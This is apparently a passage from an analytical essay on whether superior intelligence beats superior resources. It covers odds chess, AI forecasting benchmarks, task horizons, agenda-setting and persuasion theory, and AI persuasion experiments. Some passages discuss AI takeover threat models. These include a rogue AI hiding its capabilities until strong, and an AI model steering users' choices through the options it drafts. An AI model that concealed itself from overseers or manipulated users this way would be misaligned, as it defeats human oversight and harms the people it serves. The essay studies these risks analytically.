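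He tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. When Stockfish played without a queen, he started with 39 points to its 30 by the usual piece values, a lead of 30%. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, he led 27 to 18, or by 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

Leela without its queen is a much harder opponent than Stockfish without its queen, performing at a rating between 2000 and 2700 depending on the speed of the game, according to Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish is at least as strong in ordinary chess, so the most likely explanation is that only Leela's network was trained to play a weaker opponent from a losing position. titotal is still right that some handicap will be too large for any player to overcome, but his games underestimate how large it has to be, because he played an engine that didn't allow for his mistakes.

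### What chess leaves out

titotal lists several things that would help the more intelligent side outside chess, including secrets, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies. On the other hand, the imbalance in resources could be far greater than a queen. If people caught a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity. One reader replied that catching it early is itself a contest of intelligence, because a capable deceiver would not reveal itself while it was weak. This is a serious objection, since a resource advantage is no use against an opponent nobody has noticed.

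Chess also gives the engine unusually good conditions for learning. The rules never change, and by December 2025 Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games on Lichess alone. A government can't replay a financial crisis to find out which policy would have worked.

Outside chess, money can also buy better reasoning. Hedge funds are among the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

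### The argument that the long run is too chaotic

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence would matter much less in running a country or a company than in chess. They accept that AI may become far better than people at processing information, but doubt that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals would have a decisive advantage over humanity. They therefore concentrate on strategy, one of the "cognitive superpowers" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists for a future AI.

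They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A plan to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. The argument then has three premises:

- Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach, until sophisticated methods do no better than simple rules. Social outcomes depend on many people who are themselves hard to predict, so elaborate long-term plans bring diminishing returns.
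- An AI planner would face people who have AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI.
- Societies do not choose their most intelligent members as leaders, which suggests that raw cognitive ability is not what makes long-term leadership succeed.

If all three hold, an AI planner gains little from thinking further ahead, and its human opponents can match it on everything else.

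### How far ahead better forecasters can see

The best evidence on the chaos premise comes from forecasting contests, which measure whether skill still helps when people predict further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. There may still be a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict, as there is for weather forecasts at around 15 days, but less skilled forecasters fall short of it.

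AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting events a few months ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

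The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. The AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. It had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. By September, AI systems had taken first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which has a four-month horizon. However, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

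Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. The company's *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data may matter more than judgement. These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, but in the Metaculus comparison, current professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems.

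*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price before they answer. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had clearly beaten that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. This result would be expected if markets were already close to the limit of predictability, but also if there were too little data to detect a small improvement.

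Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* examines the case for a low limit on forecasting accuracy. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. But sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which makes results hard to predict. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). By this measure, prediction markets beat blind guessing by about 0.04 points in sport, while professionals beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions. The essay puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%, though this estimate rests on rough analogies.

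Nobody has rigorously tested AI forecasts over periods of years, because competent systems have not existed for long enough. A strategist also needs to know what would happen if she did one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, and experts there think the systems still trail top superforecasters. Forecasts about AI itself have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year, but AI solved one within months.

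Some long-range errors come from bias rather than chaos. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) had language models forecast an artificial series in which each number depends partly on the one before. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the rational forecast one step ahead. Further ahead, they showed the same kind of bias as people, who expect recent values to persist more than they do. These models are now old, and better reasoning could remove this kind of error, though not true randomness.

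The chaos premise is also weaker when a planner keeps revising its plan. A sailor can't forecast the wind two weeks ahead but can still reach port by correcting course every hour. An AI could make a series of good short-range decisions and use the gains from each to support the next. One developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months through a series of bets on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of typical results, but it shows how forecasts over a few months can turn into resources.

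### How long a task AI can finish

Carrying out a long plan also takes reliable work over many steps. Barak and Edelman expected this reliability to be hard to train, because an AI that learns only from the final result gets almost no signal if most attempts fail. If each step had a 5% chance of a dead end, for example, fewer than 1% of hundred-step attempts would reach the end.

Progress since then has been fast. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are much shorter when the model must succeed more often.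 Every's *The Fallacy of the 16-Hour Agent* gives the later Claude Mythos more than 16 hours at 50% success but only a little over three at 80%.

Ordinary work is messier than METR's benchmark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from two AI companies and found 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from the benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this difference depends on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of the human in its comparisons as a new hire or freelancer with little prior context, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

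These results leave Barak and Edelman's distinction largely intact. Even a 12-hour programming task is short-term in their sense if someone can test the finished program. Running a company for ten years involves thousands of tasks of that length, many of which nobody can grade at the time. But the boundary can move, since an AI that can manage a month-long project would take over much of what now counts as a manager's work, whether or not it could plan a decade ahead.

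### Whether aided humans keep up

Barak and Edelman's point about AI tools has held up well as a description of the contest between people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Top forecasters now use AI routinely, so comparisons between people and machines often involve people who already have AI help.

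Humans may, however, stop contributing to teams that pair them with AI. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that teams of people and engines used to beat engines alone at chess, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since the jump in engine strength that followed AlphaZero in 2017. Forecasting may be approaching the same stage. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says the remaining question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

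If the human adds nothing, the outcome depends on whose AI is better and whether the human can safely follow its advice. Barak and Edelman prefer an adviser that explains each decision in terms a leader can check, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. They doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI chief executive whose only explanation might be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. But a board whose competitors were already winning with such systems would be under pressure to try one.

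### What leaders' test scores show

The evidence on leaders comes from Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Barak and Edelman use these figures, where σ is one standard deviation above or below the average:

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | +0.4σ | 675 |
| Mayor | +0.6σ | 679 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | +0.6σ | 1,046 |
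| Member of parliament | +0.7σ | 802 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | +0.85σ | 1,926 |
| Economist | +1σ | 530 |
| Doctor | +1.2σ | 640 |

The average head of a large firm would score higher than about 80% of Swedish men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above the mean.

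The scores show that people also reach high office for other reasons, which may include ambition, contacts or an ability to get on with others, but they are weaker evidence about what greater intelligence would achieve in office. Among chief executives, average score and pay both rise with firm size, so ability seems to count for more in bigger jobs, or at least in getting them. The table also covers only the human range, so it cannot show what would happen if a leader read every document in the company overnight and worked on a thousand problems at once. I would therefore give this premise the least weight of the three.

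### When a gap beats resources

A simple model shows why the outcome varies so much. Suppose the stronger reasoner can set n hard problems before the contest ends, and the weaker reasoner solves each with probability p. If the weaker reasoner loses its lead after one failure, it keeps the lead with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, it has a 60% chance of keeping its lead through ten problems but only a 13% chance through forty. Raising p to 0.99 improves the second figure to 67%. A larger lead also helps, because it allows more failures. If the weaker reasoner can fail three times without losing its lead, it keeps the lead through forty problems 86% of the time, even at p = 0.95. These numbers are only illustrative, because real mistakes vary in size and tend to come in clusters.

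In the model, four conditions favour the better reasoner: many moves, room for complication, little time for the weaker side, and a handicap small enough that a few mistakes can cancel it. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz challenge that met all four, in which Leela Chess Zero gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. At first, strong titled players had three minutes or similarly little time for the whole game, and Leela scored over 86% in 300 games.

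The organiser then allowed three minutes plus one second a move. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added over a minute to the player's time. Leela's performance rating fell by more than a hundred points, although some of the drop may have come from its opponents' growing experience. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize for a positive score over 30 games. Leela often played into blocked positions in which the human could not make progress without giving material back.

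The weaker side can sometimes change these conditions. Players in the challenge found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves, so someone who only needs to avoid losing is in a better position than someone who has to win. Preparation also helps, because a player can do some of the thinking before the clock starts. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes its writer's win against Leela with an opening line about 250 years old.

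A government negotiating with a better-advised company can similarly refuse a short deadline, break a complicated contract into simpler ones, and keep the right to cancel if it has made a mistake. Its larger budget will protect it much less if it has to sign a thousand-page agreement by Friday and can't get out of it for thirty years.

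## Setting the agenda

A government that has to sign a company's thousand-page contract by Friday is at a disadvantage even before reading it, because the company wrote the text and chose the deadline. Agenda-setting means deciding which options are put to a choice, and in what order. It takes no special intelligence, since a committee chair has this power simply by being able to refuse to put a motion to the vote. But a chair who can predict how the members will vote can use it much more effectively.

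Political scientists came to agenda-setting through a dispute about how to measure power. Robert Dahl and his colleagues studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, found that different groups prevailed on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method covers only issues that reach a decision. They argued that a group also has power if it can confine decisions to issues that are safe for it, and they called this nondecision-making. If tenants can never get rents onto the council's agenda, a researcher who counts votes will miss the landlords' power. Steven Lukes later treated open victories and agenda control as two dimensions of power and added a third, in which the powerful shape what others want so that no grievance arises.

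Agenda control is hard to observe in a city, but a committee of three is enough to show how it works.

### The order of the votes

Suppose three voters choose between A, B and C by a series of majority votes on two options at a time.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A, so whichever option the group adopts, a majority would prefer another. The lecture slides *Multidimensional Spatial Voting* compare this kind of cycle to rock, paper, scissors.

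The chair first puts C against A, and then the winner against B. If everyone votes for the option they like better, C beats A and then loses to B. But voters who look ahead can see that A would beat B in the final vote and C would lose, so the first vote decides whether the outcome is A or B. Voter 3 likes C best but B least, so he votes for A, which wins both votes. The other orders work in the same way.

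| Option held back until the last vote | Winner if voters take each vote at face value | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | C |
| B | B | A |
| C | C | B |

A chair who wants B should hold back B if the voters are short-sighted and C if they are far-sighted. Like a player in the number-guessing game, she has to predict how many steps they reason as well as what they want. Suppose B is worth one point to her, C half a point and A nothing. All three voters look ahead with probability p, and otherwise none does. Holding back B earns her an average of 1 − p points, and holding back C earns p + (1 − p)/2. The two are equal at p = 1/3, where each earns two thirds of a point. If she knew which kind of voters she had, she would get B every time.

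Choosing the order at random would remove this advantage, because each option would then win a third of the time with either kind of voter. It would not stop a chair from leaving an option off the list. If she drops A, then B beats C in the only vote, and foresight doesn't help A's supporters.

### Leading a majority away from what it wants

Most policies vary by degree and on several issues at once, such as how much to tax and what to spend the money on. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when policies vary on several dimensions, a chain of majority votes generally leads from almost any policy to almost any other. The assumptions about preferences are weak. Each voter's preferences must be continuous, so that they don't jump when a policy changes slightly, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally. According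 to McKelvey, the chain can even end at a policy that is Pareto dominated, meaning that another policy would be better for some voters and worse for none.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with only four policies.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setter | w | x | y | z |
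| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The policy in force is z. The setter, who has no vote, proposes y, then x, then w. If the three voters always choose the option they prefer, without considering later votes, each proposal beats the policy before it by two votes to one. The setter ends up with her favourite, w, although every voter prefers z.

Foresight helps voters if the setter has to fix the whole list of proposals in advance, because the best she can then get is x. But if she can choose each proposal after seeing the last result, three rounds are enough for her to get w, even from voters who look ahead perfectly. If they reject y in the first round, she can still reach x in the remaining two. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept y, knowing that it leads to w. All three would do better by rejecting everything, but they can't trust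 one another to do so, because in the last round voters 2 and 3 would accept y in place of z.

Ali and colleagues prove that a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite policy whenever, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. In the standard spatial model, this condition almost always holds when there are three or more dimensions. It also holds when she can offer local spending or other transfers, and then three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. So a setter stuck in an argument about one issue has a reason to bundle it with others, including settled ones. A rule limiting each bill to a single subject would make this harder.

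Her strategy is simple. At each step she proposes the policy she likes best among those that would beat the current one, and in the example the same sequence works whether the voters are all short-sighted or all far-sighted. It can fail when the two types are mixed. Suppose voter 1 is short-sighted and the other two are far-sighted and know this about him. Working backwards through the example shows that every proposal then fails until the last round, when y passes. The setter gets her third choice instead of her first. Voter 1's short-sightedness protects the other two voters but leaves him with the policy he likes least.

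The agenda setter also needs a deadline. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which voters can reconsider a policy forever, which severely limits her power. She therefore benefits from inventing an excuse for a deadline if none exists.

Feld, Grofman and Miller find a different limit on the agenda setter's power. In their geometrical analysis of voting, it is much easier to lead a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. This is compatible with McKelvey's theorem, which guarantees that a sequence of votes away from the centre exists, but not that it is short. A committee with time for only six votes may never get far from the centre, unless the chair can offer members favours in return for their votes.

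Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied agenda control in a large flying club they belonged to and in several series of experiments. The club was to meet once and decide the size and composition of its aircraft fleet by majority vote. Plott and Levine had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Preliminary discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, over which members still held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone who controls only the agenda can apparently control the group's decision. They could not say where that range ended or exactly which principles the influence depended on.

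The club seems close to an ideal case for an agenda setter, because it held a single meeting, its members disagreed, and there were far too many options for any member to compare. More than 99% of the original possibilities were also gone before the agenda existed. Members would presumably have been harder to steer if they had known each other's views well, or if they had met every month and could reopen the question.

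### Take it or leave it

A setter can also do well with a single proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget. If the voters reject it, they get a status quo set by law. The official wants the largest budget that will pass, perhaps because they sincerely believe the service is important.

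Suppose the decisive voter's ideal budget is 50, the status quo is 20, and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The status quo is 30 below her ideal, so she will accept any budget between 20 and 80. The official asks for 79 and gets it. A budget of 50 would easily beat 79 in a vote, but only the official can propose one and the official won't propose 50.

A worse status quo gives the official more power:

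| Status quo | The voter accepts anything up to about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 or more | no increase |

Oddly, the voter ends up with a budget of about 60 if the law lets the official spend 40 without approval, but about 100 if he needs approval for all spending and the status quo is 0. Romer and Rosenthal therefore warn that zero-base budgeting, in which a programme's funding lapses unless legislators renew it, may strengthen the agencies it is meant to restrain. In one of their examples, if a bridge is bad enough, voters approve a replacement at a price they would all like to reduce.

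They proposed to test the model on school districts in Oregon, where the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its 1916 tax base, increased by 6% a year. Officials could not change that history, so if the model is right, districts with a low base should spend more today, other things being equal. Competition between proposals would remove the effect.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what the voters want, and a simple example shows how much this knowledge helps him. Suppose he thinks the decisive voter's ideal is either 45 or 55, with equal probability, and the status quo is still 20. The most she would accept is then about 70 or about 90. If he asks for 90, he is equally likely to get 90 or 20, an average of 55, so he asks for 70, which she will accept in either case. If he could tell which voter he faced, he would get 70 half the time and 90 half the time,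 an average of 80. The extra 10 comes entirely from better prediction, and a voter with an ideal of 55 ends up with 90 instead of 70, further from the budget she wants.

A rival setter, or the right to amend the setter's proposal, would protect voters against this kind of setter. Romer and Rosenthal note that groups who want lower spending have good reason to organise, but that doing so may be very costly. They leave open whether competition to set the agenda would bring the budget down to the median voter's ideal or leave the setter with part of his advantage. Even where citizens can put their own proposals on the ballot, as in California, producing one is expensive.

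### Computation as a barrier

All these setters have to work out which agenda will succeed. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, asked how much computing this takes. They assumed that the chair knows every voter's preferences and that everyone votes sincerely. They chose assumptions that favour the chair because, if rigging a vote is hard even then, it should be at least as hard in practice.

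Choosing the order of pairwise votes is easy with a computer. The chair works out the winner of every possible pair. Starting from her favourite, she marks each option it beats, then each option that those beat, and so on. If she reaches every option, she puts them to the vote in order of their distance from her favourite, furthest first, and her favourite wins. In the three-voter example, B beats C and C beats A, so to make B win she calls A against C and then brings in B. With 300 options and 100 voters, the comparisons take about 300 × 300 × 100, or nine million, steps. A computer does this in a moment, but it is impractical by hand.

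Other kinds of rigging are much harder. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, a chair might add spoiler candidates to split a rival's support. But each spoiler may also take votes from her own candidate or let a third candidate win. In a small example from Bartholdi and colleagues, only one of the 32 possible combinations of five spoilers works. With 50 possible spoilers, there are about a thousand trillion combinations. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method is guaranteed to solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size).

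Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using computational difficulty as a defence against voters who misstate their preferences. A theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite says that with three or more candidates, voters can sometimes gain by doing this under every reasonable voting rule. Under most common rules, a voter who knows the other votes can easily find a lie that works by ranking her favourite first and then filling each lower place with a candidate who would not overtake her favourite. Bartholdi and colleagues found a rule, similar to a tie-break in chess tournaments, under which this method fails. Candidates score by how many others they beat in pairwise contests, and ties go to the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Helping one candidate can therefore also help another who beat that candidate,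 and finding a successful lie is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Such a proof gives only worst-case protection. It shows that some elections are hard to manipulate, but not that any particular election is. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded that real elections might be small enough to solve by brute force, that real preferences might follow patterns that make manipulation easier, and that rules of thumb might work well.

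Later research mostly confirmed these worries. In *AI's War on Manipulation*, Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) review evidence that manipulation is usually easy. For the Borda count, in which voters give points by rank, a simple algorithm sometimes misses a manipulation available to a group of voters, but it always finds one if the group gains one more member. Other results show that, under nearly any sensible rule, a randomly chosen lie works often enough for a computer to find a good one by repeated trial. Those results assume that all rankings are equally likely, but real votes are much less random, so Faliszewski and Procaccia do not regard the question as settled.

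Unequal computing power weakens the barrier further. A voter can always try every possible ranking of the candidates. At one ranking a second, this takes two minutes with five candidates and 42 days with ten. A computer that tests a billion rankings a second needs about four milliseconds for ten candidates, 22 minutes for 15 and 77 years for 20. Neither side can therefore manipulate a 20-candidate vote by brute force, but with 15 candidates the side with the fast computer can, while everyone else votes honestly under a rule they believe to be safe. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only 17 candidates in the same 22 minutes. A better algorithm could raise the limit much further, and the side that reasons better is more likely to find one. Faliszewski and Procaccia add that software agents have the patience for such calculations and no moral obligation to vote honestly.

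The theory behind the barrier has also become less secure. In 1987 Bartholdi and colleagues took NP-completeness as a sign that the work probably grows exponentially with some feature of the election, often the number of candidates. The Exponential Time Hypothesis made a precise claim of this kind about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. This doesn't necessarily make elections easy to rig, because translating an election into 3-SAT can make the problem much larger. P versus NP also remains open, so there may still be no polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. But designers of voting systems can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that the hardest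 cases take exponential time.

### When an AI system drafts the options

Someone who asks an AI model for three ways to reorganise a department lets the model set the agenda. She keeps the formal right to choose, but real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, may have moved to whoever or whatever drew up the list. As with the flying club's fleet, most of the possibilities are gone before she chooses, and she may never learn what they were.

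The model can affect the result without having a goal of its own. If it regularly leaves out unusual plans, fewer departments will adopt them, even though nobody intended this. The danger is greater if the model, or the company that runs it, benefits from a particular choice. The model could then behave like Romer and Rosenthal's official and offer the most expensive plan that still looks better to the user than doing nothing. To do this well, it would need a good estimate of what the user will accept, and users often reveal this when they explain their budget and what is wrong with the present arrangement.

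Anthropic's Project Deal experiment offers some indirect evidence on whether people would notice. Participants with weaker AI agents mostly did not, even with four markets to compare, and a person with a single shortlist has less to compare. But those agents were bargaining with each other, and nobody had designed them to steer their own users, so the experiment doesn't show how well deliberate steering would work.

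AI also makes it easier to compete with an agenda setter. Romer and Rosenthal's official gets 79 because nobody else can put an alternative to the vote, and part of the reason may be the work needed to write one. A councillor who receives a 300-page budget can now have her own AI model draft a rival budget overnight. She can also use a second company's model to look for options the first one left out, although models with similar training may leave out similar options.

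A member's draft makes no difference if the chair refuses to put it to a vote. Where members have a right to propose amendments, I expect technology that makes drafting easier to weaken whoever sets the agenda, since a single proposal near the middle of the members' views is enough to defeat an extreme one. The same technology is more likely to help the agenda setter if one office controls which proposals get a vote, because that office can use it to estimate how much the members will accept.

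## Shaping what people take the facts to mean

An agenda setter controls which options people can choose. Someone can also influence choices without changing the options, by changing what people believe about them or even, in Lukes's third dimension of power, what people want. One way to do this is to control which facts people learn. Another is narrative control, which is influence over how people interpret the facts they have. Publishing every record would defeat a persuader who relies on controlling the facts, but not one who is better at explaining them.

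### Choosing which facts come out

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that someone who controls the facts can benefit even when the audience reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

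If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, and if he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He gets the most convictions with a test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then test positive. Exactly half of those who test positive are guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict all 60.

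She is reasoning correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, only requires her estimates of guilt to average out to the 30% she started with. Her estimate falls to zero in 40 of 100 cases and rises to 50% in the other 60, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor loses nothing when her estimate falls, because she would have acquitted at 30% anyway.

The evidence doesn't make her decisions more accurate, though. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's test, she is right in all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions, which is also 70. Romer and Rosenthal's official treated the voter much the same way by asking for the largest budget the voter would accept.

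The prosecutor has to predict the judge's standard of proof, but he doesn't have to be cleverer than she is. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure, his best test gives 0.3/0.9, or about 33 convictions in 100 cases. If he designs the test for a judge who needs 50% and she needs 60%, a positive result never convinces her and he gets no convictions. A prosecutor who knew every judge's standard could design each test to just meet it, so a judge's best protection is to order the tests herself.

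### Supplying the story

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a persuader who cannot add or hide facts and can only offer a story of how the facts arose. For example, presidential candidates who do badly in the Iowa caucuses often tell donors that Iowa is good at picking corn but New Hampshire picks presidents. In this theory, a story, which the paper calls a model, is precise enough to give the probability of what happened. The listener adopts the story that makes the known facts most probable, out of those she has heard.

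Suppose a fund manager loses money for two years and then makes money for two. An investor wants to estimate his chance of making money next year. Before seeing his record, she considers every success rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If his skill is constant, the probability of this record is the average of θ²(1 − θ)² over all those rates, which is 1/30. A salesman tells her that the manager changed his methods after the second year, so the first two years no longer count. On this account, the two losses and the two wins each have a probability of 1/3, so the whole record has a probability of 1/9. That is more than three times as high, so she adopts the salesman's account.

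Her forecast for next year is (wins + 1)/(years + 2), counting only the years that the story treats as relevant. The salesman could also have put the change elsewhere:

| Story | Probability of the record | Forecast of a good year |
|---|---|---|
| Skill never changed | 1/30 | 50% |
| Skill changed after year 1 | 1/24 | 60% |
| Skill changed after year 2 | 1/9 | 75% |
| Skill changed after year 3 | 1/24 | 67% |

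All three stories about a change fit the record better than constant skill does, even if the manager's skill was in fact constant. This often happens by chance. If each year's result is a coin toss, there are 16 equally likely four-year records, and in eight of them some story with a single change both fits better than constant skill and raises the forecast.

More data may help the salesman, because a longer record gives him more points at which he can claim that something changed. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who assumes constant skill puts the next company's chance of success at 57%. If the investor accepts the story that "this time is different", the estimate rises to 80%, and the record is about five times more likely under that story than if skill were constant.

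Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can assess a story but not invent one, much as an audience can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write it. The investor's mistake is to judge each story only by how well it fits the facts, ignoring how many stories the salesman could have told and how rarely managers change their methods. If she believed that only one manager in ten changes methods during four years, and that the change is equally likely to come after any of the first three years, she would put the probability that this manager had changed at about 18%, and her forecast would be 54% instead of 75%. The salesman won't suggest this correction, though it is easy to make once someone does.

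This is a cognitive asymmetry because both sides have the same four results, but the salesman is better at finding explanations for them. His power is limited because the better a story explains the facts, the less those facts can change the listener's mind. For example, a persuader can't use one successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James. If making a free throw were a sign of such rare talent, hardly anyone would make one. Persuasion is easier when the usual explanation makes the results surprising, or when the results contain a lot of randomness, as financial results do.

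Hearing the truth from someone else may not protect listeners, because they adopt the story that best fits the data. In the fund example, the true story gives the record a probability of 1/30, while the false one gives it 1/9. A rival might counter the false story more effectively with another false one. If he says that outside events were bound to produce exactly those four results, the record has a probability of 1 under his story and reveals nothing about skill, so the forecast returns to 50%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to push rivals towards stories that fit the data too well, so listeners learn little from it. That would save the investor from an inflated forecast, but it would also let a bad manager explain away a bad record.

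Private messages give the persuader another advantage because they can differ from one listener to the next. Two listeners who start with different beliefs may need different stories to persuade them, and someone who addresses them both in public has to choose one.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

An AI model can hold a separate private conversation with every listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models from four companies with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with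 an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median), issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
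| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research on average | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The best persuader in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the persuader's group. AI's lead was 7.0 points with people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 with people who knew more, so knowledge protected people only slightly.

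Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours of coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

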